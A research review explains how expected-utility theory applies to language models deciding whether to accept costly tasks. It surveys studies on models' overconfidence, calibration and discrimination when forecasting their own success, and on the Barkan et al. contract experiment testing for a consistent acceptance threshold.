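# Expected-utility rationality in language models' decisions to accept or decline costly tasks

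## Deciding whether to attempt a task: expected utility and the break-even probability

Expected utility theory is the usual account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent following it rates how good each possible outcome of an option would be, weights each rating by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Researchers apply the theory to large language models because people give them tasks where a failed attempt is worse than no attempt, so the models have to identify which tasks to decline. In a typical test, researchers ask a model for its chance of success at a task, let it accept or decline, and check whether its decision is consistent with the chance it stated.

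In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) repeatedly offered programming problems to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. After reading a problem, the model could accept or decline it. If it accepted, it earned 1 dollar for code that passed every test case and paid 1 dollar for code that failed any of them. If it declined, it got 0.

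An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, yielding a payoff of 1, and fails with probability 1 − *p*, yielding −1. The expected payoff of accepting is therefore *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The expected payoff of declining is 0, so accepting is better in expectation whenever *p* is above one half.

### The break-even probability

The same steps work for any stakes. With a reward *b* for success and a penalty *c* for failure, the expected payoff of an attempt is

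*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p*(*b* + *c*) − *c*,

and this is positive exactly when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which attempting and declining have equal expected payoff. It depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, so an offer of 1,000 dollars against 4,000 has the same break-even probability as an offer of 1 dollar against 4. The task's difficulty and the model's ability strongly affect the decision, but only through *p*. In terms of odds, attempting has the higher expected payoff when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds *c*/*b*.

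Many attempts also use resources whether or not they succeed, such as computing time or hours that could have gone to other work. Barkan and colleagues note that this is common in long, multi-step tasks. If *k* is the value of those resources, the expected payoff falls by *k* and the break-even probability rises to (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*). With a reward of 1, a penalty of 1 and a *k* of 0.2, the break-even probability is 1.2/2, or 0.6. When *k* equals or exceeds the reward, the break-even probability is at least 1, so the expected payoff can't be positive even if success is certain.

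Raising the penalty raises the break-even probability, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 1. With a reward of 1 and no cost of trying, the break-even probability is 1/2 at a penalty of 1, 4/5 at a penalty of 4, and 100/101, or about 0.99, at a penalty of 100. A model with a true 95% chance of solving a problem should accept it at a penalty of 1, where the attempt is worth 0.90 on average, and at a penalty of 4, where it is worth 0.75. At a penalty of 100, the model should decline because the attempt loses 4.05 on average.

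High penalties also require much more precise probability estimates. At a penalty of 100, a 98% chance of success gives an expected loss of 1.02, while a 99.5% chance gives an expected gain of about 0.50. Few people could tell whether they were 98% or 99.5% confident, and a model that reports its confidence in steps of five percentage points cannot express the difference.

### Utility, and whose probability goes into the formula

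Expected utility theory drops the assumption, made so far, that a dollar lost counts exactly as much as a dollar gained. It uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose losing a dollar is one and a half times as bad for an agent as winning a dollar is good. If it is offered a bet that wins or loses $1, it should accept only when the probability of winning is above 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. This agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The bet's break-even probability is still 0.5, since the stakes have not changed, but the agent's acceptance threshold, the probability above which it actually takes the bet, is 0.6.

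The modern theory goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They measured utility by finding the point at which a person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk might be offered either a cup of coffee or an equal chance of tea or milk. If they take the coffee, they value the step from milk to coffee more than the step from coffee to tea. Varying the odds until they are indifferent gives coffee's exact position on the scale between milk and tea. The decision to accept or decline a task has the same structure. Declining is the sure thing, since nothing happens, and accepting is the gamble. A consistent agent's acceptance threshold is the probability of success at which it is indifferent between the two.

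Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. In their usual modern form, the axioms require that the agent can compare any two options (completeness) and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C (transitivity). A small enough chance of a very good or very bad outcome must not overturn a preference (continuity), and a component shared by two gambles must not affect the choice between them (independence). The scale is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Utility in this sense summarises a pattern of choices, so we can ask whether a language model's choices have that pattern without supposing that it enjoys money.

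Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered gambles with known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. They took probability to be long-run frequency because treating it as a subjective estimate would not serve their purpose. A model looking at a new programming problem is not told its chance of success, so the theory needs the agent's own probabilities. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey supplied this idea in the 1920s. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

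The statistician Leonard Savage worked the idea out in full in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954. He defends the view that a probability measures one individual's confidence that a proposition is true. His theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown facts obey his axioms, the agent behaves as though it maximised expected utility with a single set of probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

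Researchers who test language models usually take a shortcut and ask the model to state its probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether the stated probability is also the one that drives the model's decisions. Savage's "rational" person is also idealised in having no uncertainty about mathematical propositions that logic can decide. Part of a model's doubt about whether its code will work is uncertainty of this kind.

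The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four main challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. The first two hardly arise with one-dollar contracts. The other two could, because a model may have no precise probability to report, and its caution may take a form that no utility function captures.

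### What the theory leaves open

These axioms don't require an agent's beliefs to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the approach as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may therefore differ in how confident they are in the same proposition.

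Suppose a model states a 95% chance of success at a task but actually succeeds at such tasks 10% of the time. It accepts an offer to gain 1 if it succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. The expected payoff is +0.90 using its stated probability and −0.80 using the true one. Accepting is a bad bet, but it is coherent, meaning that it maximises expected utility given the model's stated probability.

On other readings of the theory, that acceptance would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* notes that the formalism works equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Calling a model's choice "rational" therefore tells us little unless we know which probability was used in the calculation.

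*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes the same distinction between two ways of assessing a decision maker. An assessor can compare choices with an external key of correct answers, or can check whether the choices are consistent with each other in the way a stated standard requires. An agent can pass either assessment and fail the other. Helzner prefers the second, internal assessment, partly because a key is often unavailable. In a study of insurance claims, for example, no list of correct decisions existed, and experts would have disagreed about one. Code either passes its tests or fails them, so researchers can apply both assessments to the same decisions about programming tasks.

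The outcome of a single task is weak evidence of whether a model was right to attempt it. A model with a true 95% chance of success still fails one time in twenty, and it was right to try even on the tasks it fails. Judging whether a model's probability estimates are accurate requires results from many tasks.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

The table gives invented figures for ten tasks. The probabilities are in-advance estimates, which the model states before attempting any of the tasks. An estimate made after writing an answer may help someone decide whether to trust the answer, but it comes too late to help the model decide whether to attempt the task.

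| Task | Stated probability | Result when attempted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | success |
| B | 95% | success |
| C | 92% | success |
| D | 90% | failure |
| E | 87% | success |
| F | 81% | failure |
| G | 75% | failure |
| H | 68% | failure |
| I | 60% | failure |
| J | 54% | failure |

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that it solves 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% chance of success. The model in the table is badly calibrated. Its stated probabilities average 92% on tasks A to E, of which it solves 80%, and about 68% on tasks F to J, of which it solves none.

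Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Here the average is 80% and the success rate is 40%, so the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. For example, a model might assign an 80% chance of success to each of five tasks and solve three, then assign 20% to each of five others and solve two. Its average stated probability and success rate are both 50%, so its overconfidence is zero even though it is miscalibrated on both groups.

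Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities rank tasks the model can do above tasks it cannot. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of solved tasks with stated probabilities above a cut-off against the share of failed tasks above it, as the cut-off falls from 100% to 0%. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table has four successes and six failures, which make 24 pairs. The model ranks 23 of them correctly and errs only in giving task D, which it failed, a higher probability than task E, which it solved. Its AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

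This model's estimates distinguish fairly well between tasks it can and cannot do, but it would still lose money. If it is offered all ten tasks at a reward of $1 and a penalty of $1, and it values money at face value, it accepts them all because every stated probability is above 0.5. It then succeeds four times, fails six times and loses $2. Accepting only the tasks above 85% would have earned it $3. AUROC cannot detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the estimates, so subtracting 40 points from each of them would not change it.

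Calibration is also of limited use without discrimination. A model that states 40% for each of the ten tasks is perfectly calibrated on this set but has an AUROC of 0.5. It declines all ten and earns nothing. This is better than losing 2 dollars, but the model misses every task it could have solved.

### Two separate ways to decide badly

A model can misjudge its chance of success, or it can choose badly given its estimate. An example helps separate these errors. Suppose a model is offered a task with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 4 for failure, and its true chance of success is 60%. The break-even probability is 80%, so declining is the better choice, assuming for now that the model's utility is linear in money.

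| | Accurate probability (states 60%) | Biased probability (states 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent choice** | declines, payoff 0 | accepts, loses 1.00 on average |
| **Incoherent choice** | accepts, loses 1.00 on average | declines, payoff 0 |

The model that states 90% and accepts has an expected gain of 0.50 by its own estimate, so its decision is correct given that estimate. The model that states 60% and accepts estimates its ability correctly but ignores the estimate, and it loses the same amount as the first. The model that states 90% and declines takes the right action because its two errors cancel. Payoffs alone therefore cannot identify the fault, and a test has to record the stated probability along with the decision. Barkan and colleagues recorded both and concluded that the models they tested were overconfident but made approximately coherent decisions.

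Incoherence is harder to establish than the table suggests, because the assumption about money may be wrong. If the break-even probability is 80%, a model that declines a task with a 90% chance of success may be risk averse, and one that accepts a task with a 60% chance may like risk. Either choice is coherent under some utility function. But if the same model makes both choices, with the same stakes and the same winnings so far, no utility function that rises with money fits both. Real agents will show some inconsistency of this sort, so Helzner measures coherence by degree, on a scale from choices unrelated to expected utility to choices that always maximise it.

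## How far models' stated chances of success are from the truth

Researchers can check a model's stated probabilities of success without attaching stakes to the tasks. They ask for an estimate, have the model attempt the task regardless, and compare estimates with results over many tasks. In most such tests the estimates are too high, often by 20 percentage points or more, but they usually help somewhat in predicting which tasks the model can do.

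### Asking before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues collected in-advance estimates in their first experiment by showing each model a Python problem, telling it not to solve the problem, and asking how likely a single attempt was to be correct. The model had to reply with only a percentage. The prompt also warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers wanted careful estimates but did not explicitly tell the models to avoid overconfidence. They separately gave each model the same problems to solve and checked its code.

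A model's confidence in a finished answer is different from its forecast before it starts. Once it has written its code, it can check that particular attempt for errors, but beforehand it can only judge how it tends to do on problems of that kind. Good calibration on finished answers therefore does not guarantee good forecasts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recorded how confident Claude Fable 5 was in its answers to research questions. On the plain version of the questions, the model gave 97 answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct. These results do not show whether it could have predicted its success before looking for the answers.

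Hidden reasoning blurs the difference between forecasting success and judging a finished answer. Many models now reason privately before they reply, which gives them enough room to solve a short programming problem. A model asked for a forecast may therefore write and check the code first, then report its confidence in the result. To ensure that the estimates were forecasts, Barkan and colleagues used models without hidden reasoning or set the reasoning allowance to zero. Their results therefore describe reasoning models only with reasoning switched off. Longer tasks avoid the problem because the model has to run commands and read their output, which it cannot do in private reasoning.

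### Forecasts for single tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models released in 2024 and 2025 on the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most models' estimates separated the problems they solved from those they failed better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5.

The researchers also ranked the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Discrimination was low in the least capable Claude models, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. Overall, models that were better at programming were not reliably better at predicting which programs they could write.

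More recent models show the same bias on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three open-weight models on jobs that an agent carries out by typing terminal commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The models were GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion each. Each model estimated its chance of success on each task five times, seeing only the task description, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured the true success rate from up to 32 attempts per task, so they could compare each estimate with a rate instead of a single success or failure.

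| Model | Success rate, TBLite (easier) | Overconfidence | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task involving a web service with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

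Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems, a gap of about 51 points. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it later resolved.

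Part of this gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Even if its estimates were right on average over all open problems, with some too high and others too low, picking only problems with high estimates would favour the ones it had overrated, so its estimates for the chosen set would be too high. The experiment also didn't fix the amount of effort per problem, so it is unclear exactly what event each probability referred to. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model's average bias. It is more informative about what happens when a model chooses its own tasks, since a model that accepts only tasks with high estimates selects in the same way.

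### Estimates made during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues found that models' estimates mostly did not improve once the models had seen the code and tried a few things, although the researchers had expected them to. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models, all from 2024 and 2025, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the model has to fix a reported issue in a real software repository. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution. The researchers told the models that the test was about accurate estimates and not about solving the tasks.

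All the models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination (how well their estimates separated tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail) rose early on and then fell below its starting level. Their estimates first rose quickly on the tasks they eventually solved, and then estimates on the failed tasks slowly caught up. Discrimination improved step by step in most OpenAI models, but only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) discriminated significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call.

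Four of the ten configurations used hidden reasoning: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and discrimination, although the researchers had expected reasoning to help with calibration and with noticing mistakes.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to fix software and another agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance that the fix would succeed. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the repository but could not run or change code, so it could not try out a solution. During the work it saw the first agent's progress, and afterwards it saw the proposed patch. The researchers used three models from late 2025 and early 2026 and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines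 on average. The table gives the average stated probabilities.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

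The paper's headline result, that agents succeed 22% of the time but predict 77%, comes from Gemini 3 Pro judging finished patches. The model's forecasts before starting work were much worse, averaging 99%, so they hardly distinguished easy tasks from hard ones (AUROC 0.53).

The estimates fell during the work for all three models, and by the last checkpoint Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points. The estimates fell by similar amounts whether the fix eventually succeeded or failed, so the drop alone does not show that they improved. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes (46 points against 38), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 between the first and last checkpoints. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

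Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the estimates either. AUROC was lower after the work than before for all three models: 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini, and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

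Telling the agent to look for bugs before estimating reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two models did detect errors, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost of an estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52.

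Other research also finds that failure is hard to predict. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested standard measures of uncertainty on five models, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, as they worked on long research tasks. The measures predicted failure poorly until the agent was 80–90% of the way through, when most of the resources had already been used. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that, for a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, the number of steps ranked outcomes within a task better than the agent's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.65).

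### Forecasts by models from late 2026

The broadest test of recent models uses simulated household robots. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 tasks each, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. The models received a first-person image of the room and a text description of nearby objects. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding, and left the model to notice.

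Before, during and after each run, the model listed the task requirements it predicted it would meet by the end, and gave a probability that the list was exactly right. This probability equals a stated chance of success only when the list contains every requirement. The list usually contained them all, because the models began by predicting nearly complete success.

The table reports expected calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sorted forecasts into ten bands by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. Most of the error was overconfidence.

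| Model | Calibration error before the run | Calibration error after the run | AUROC before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 points | 13.7 points | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 | 9.2 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 | 13.0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 | 19.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 | 27.0 | 0.87 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 | 22.1 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 | 33.1 | 0.72 |
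| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 | 35.4 | 0.81 |

These models distinguished successes from failures fairly well even when their calibration was very poor. GPT-6 Luna had the best AUROC before the run but a calibration error of 35 points.

All eight models' forecasts became more accurate over time, unlike those of the Sonnet models on SWE-bench. The models changed the content of a forecast in only 12.5% of consecutive reports, but when they did, its accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points on average. One likely reason for the difference from SWE-bench is that a robot can often see whether a requirement has been met, while a programmer cannot see the hidden tests.

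The models still misread some of what they saw, and they often reported progress after a step that had changed nothing. In one run, the robot dropped its bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor. When a model made such a false report and also changed its forecast, predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

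Some recent models overestimate how well they did, and at least one usually underestimates it. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate the share of hidden tests their work passed, which is different from a probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

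### How people do on the same questions

People are often overconfident too. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks between late 2023 and March 2025. In three of their five studies, participants predicted how many items they would get right after a short practice round with feedback, then estimated their score again at the end. The practice gave them slightly more to go on than a model has when it reads a new task. The table covers a game of guessing what sketches depict, with 164 people, and a trivia quiz, with 110. Each chatbot played the game 30 times and took the quiz 100 times.

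| Task | Participant | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
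| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

In another 30-question quiz, about an unnamed university, people predicted 18.0 correct answers and got 15.5. ChatGPT-4o predicted 22.7 and got 16.3, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 predicted 18.9 and got 19.3.

On average, people's forecasts were closer to the truth than those of ChatGPT and Gemini in most of these comparisons. But averaging makes people look more accurate than they are individually, because their errors cancel out. Cash and colleagues also measured how far each participant's forecast was from their own score. In the university quiz, people missed by 4.8 questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 1.1 and ChatGPT-4o by 6.4. People and models ranked individual answers about equally well for the sketches (AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79), and both were close to chance on the university quiz.

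People and chatbots differed most clearly in the estimates they gave after the task. People's estimates became more accurate in the sketch game and somewhat more accurate in the university quiz, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's never improved and usually got worse. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article by Bittel, reports that only the humans could adjust. This overstates the result, since Claude Haiku improved in both quizzes and Claude Sonnet in one.

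### Why the estimates are too high

Oppenheimer told Bittel that "We still don't know exactly how AI estimates its confidence". Researchers have tested a few explanations, but mostly for confidence in answers rather than for forecasts about tasks the model hasn't attempted yet.

The best-supported explanation for models' overconfidence is how they are trained. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the first stage generally produces well-calibrated probabilities for the next word and that the later training makes the calibration worse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues traced the problem to training methods that optimise a reward, which made models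 overconfident, while models that learned by imitating example answers tended towards calibration.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared different rewards for training three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The models were most overconfident when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Such a reward does not encourage a model to report doubt, because a wrong answer receives the same reward at 99% confidence as at 30%.

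Some training rewards may discourage models from expressing doubt. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty above the same answer without it in only 0.7% to 10% of comparisons, depending on the question set. A model trained on such scores would learn not to hedge even when it is wrong. Other reward models in the test had a weaker bias, and one scored the hedged version higher most of the time on one question set.

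*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced models' inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is correct. All the models it studied had been through instruction training, so the idea that this training created the components is still a conjecture.

Models sometimes favour their own writing, but this cannot be the main reason they overrate their own patches. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own patches and each other's. Both models were overconfident about both sets, and both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

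Cash and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both still untested. Models may repeat the way people in their training text express confidence, and they may lack the cues people get from doing a task, such as noticing that an answer was slow to come to mind.

Weak sensitivity to difficulty probably also contributes. If a model's estimates change less than its success rate does, they will be too high on hard tasks and may be too low on easy ones. This fits the terminal tasks, where overconfidence was greater on the harder benchmark, and Claude Opus 5, which estimated an 86% chance of success on tasks where its success rate was nearly perfect. But it does not explain why Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were at 99% rather than lower.

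## The contract experiment and the test for a consistent acceptance threshold

Estimates that are too high lead to bad decisions only if the model acts on them. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, an earlier post by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) on the same programming problems, the models only gave estimates, and a formula accepted any contract with a stated probability above break-even. At equal stakes, GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that the formula accepted every contract. The researchers warned that a model might choose differently from what its estimates imply. In the second experiment of their later paper, Barkan and colleagues had the models decide for themselves.

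### Nine contracts in a row

In each run, a model received nine contracts one after another. Each contract was a Python problem from BigCodeBench, with a reward of $1 for success and a penalty of $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed. If it declined, it never found out whether it would have succeeded. Either way, it then saw its total profit so far and the next contract. All earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in its context.

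The researchers wanted each contract to have a 50% chance of success for every model, so they used only the 271 problems that all the models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the other 676. Each sequence had nine problems, and they used each of the 2⁹ (512) possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable problems once. They filled each place with a random problem of the right kind, never repeating one within a sequence. Almost all the models got the same 512 sequences, or 4,608 decisions per model.

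The exceptions were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the researchers had built the sequences. If one of these models had failed a supposedly solvable problem, the researchers replaced that problem with another from the 271 that the model had solved. If the model had solved a supposedly unsolvable problem, they replaced that problem with one the model had failed.

Using every arrangement once means that exactly half of the contracts at each position are solvable, and that earlier results give no clue about the next contract. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

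½*a* − ½*b*.

Accepting every contract, declining every contract and tossing a coin all earn $0 on average. A model with perfect foresight earns $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over a full sequence. One that accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 60% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.15 per contract. These figures are slightly idealised, because the model writes new code for each contract it accepts and may fail a problem it solved before.

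### The instructions and the reply

The researchers told each model that it was a software contractor whose goal was to maximise profit. They warned it that some contracts were very challenging and that it had only one attempt at each. They also told it to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", and to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

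These instructions conflict. A model that maximises average profit should accept at any probability above 50%, but few people would call themselves confident of something they thought 55% likely. A model that declines at a stated 70% may therefore be following the advice rather than being cautious itself.

Advice of this kind can have a large effect. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer 72% of questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, when the prompt urged caution, compared with 35% when the prompt was neutral. Under both wordings, the models in that study declined more often on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right.

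For each contract, the model had to reply in a single line, giving its estimated likelihood of success as a percentage and then YES or NO. Stating the estimate first may itself have made the decision agree with it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, as in their first experiment.

### How the test works

Barkan and colleagues count a model's decisions as rational if the model accepts a contract exactly when the probability it states is above some threshold, and if its choices maximise the expected value of a utility function that rises with profit.

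The first condition follows from expected utility theory, since a consistent agent accepts a contract when the probability of success is above the level at which it is indifferent, and declines when it is below. That level can depend on wealth, because an agent that is $4 ahead may care less about losing a dollar than one that has just broken even.

The researchers therefore grouped each model's offers by the model's profit at the time, which could range from −$8 to $8. Within each group, they looked for the threshold that correctly predicted the most decisions. A threshold predicts that the model will accept if its stated probability is above the threshold and decline if it is below. The group's score is the share of decisions that the best threshold predicts correctly, and the model's score is the average over groups.

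The table gives invented figures for ten offers that a model received when its profit was zero.

| Offer | Stated probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | accept |
| 2 | 92% | accept |
| 3 | 90% | accept |
| 4 | 88% | accept |
| 5 | 85% | decline |
| 6 | 80% | accept |
| 7 | 75% | decline |
| 8 | 70% | decline |
| 9 | 60% | decline |
| 10 | 50% | decline |

No threshold predicts all ten decisions, because the model declined at 85% and accepted at 80%. Thresholds of 78% and 86% each score 90%, with the first wrong only on offer 5 and the second only on offer 6. The data do not show which is closer to the model's real threshold, so anything calculated from that threshold is also uncertain.

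The break-even probability predicts the model's decisions much less well. A threshold of 50% implies that the model will accept the first nine offers and decline the tenth, which matches only six of its ten decisions. The test does not penalise the model for this, because it measures whether the model has a threshold at all, not whether that threshold maximises average profit.

Barkan and colleagues report scores close to 1 for all the models they tested. They conclude that the models apply a decision threshold quite consistently, and that a model's stated confidence strongly predicts its decisions.

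### Comparing the score with the acceptance rate

A model can get a high score without having a threshold. Suppose a model states 90% for each of ten contracts, accepts nine and declines one at random. A threshold of zero predicts that it will accept all ten, which is right for nine of them, so the model scores 90%. That is the same score as the model in the table, although this model's stated probabilities have nothing to do with its choices. Any model that accepts 95% of its offers, or declines 95% of them, scores at least 95%.

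One remedy is to compare the best threshold with the best constant guess. The model in the table accepted five offers and declined five, so guessing "accept" every time gives five errors. The best threshold gives one, which is 80% fewer. For the model that always states 90%, both methods give one error, so the threshold removes none.

Another remedy is to measure, using AUROC, how well stated probabilities rank accepted offers above declined ones. The model in the table ranks 24 of 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96, while the model that always states 90% gets 0.5. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this measure to a model's internal confidence signal, calculated from the scores the model gives to possible answers. The signal had an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting when the model would decline.

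Real models can come close to the extreme case. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on factual questions that they could answer or decline. One model, Tulu 3 8B, declined only 4% of 500 questions under one scoring rule, so a threshold of zero would predict 96% of its decisions. When Moon asked how confident it was in its answers, it reported 90% or higher 99% of the time, which left too few low ratings to check whether it declined more often when it was less confident.

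In the contract experiment, the acceptance rate has to be compared with the score separately at each level of profit. A model could ignore its stated probabilities, accept every contract while its profit is zero or more, and decline every contract once its profit is negative. At any given level of profit it would make the same choice every time, so a threshold would predict 100% of its decisions. Its overall acceptance rate would not reveal this, because it would accept about 44% of contracts over the 512 sequences.

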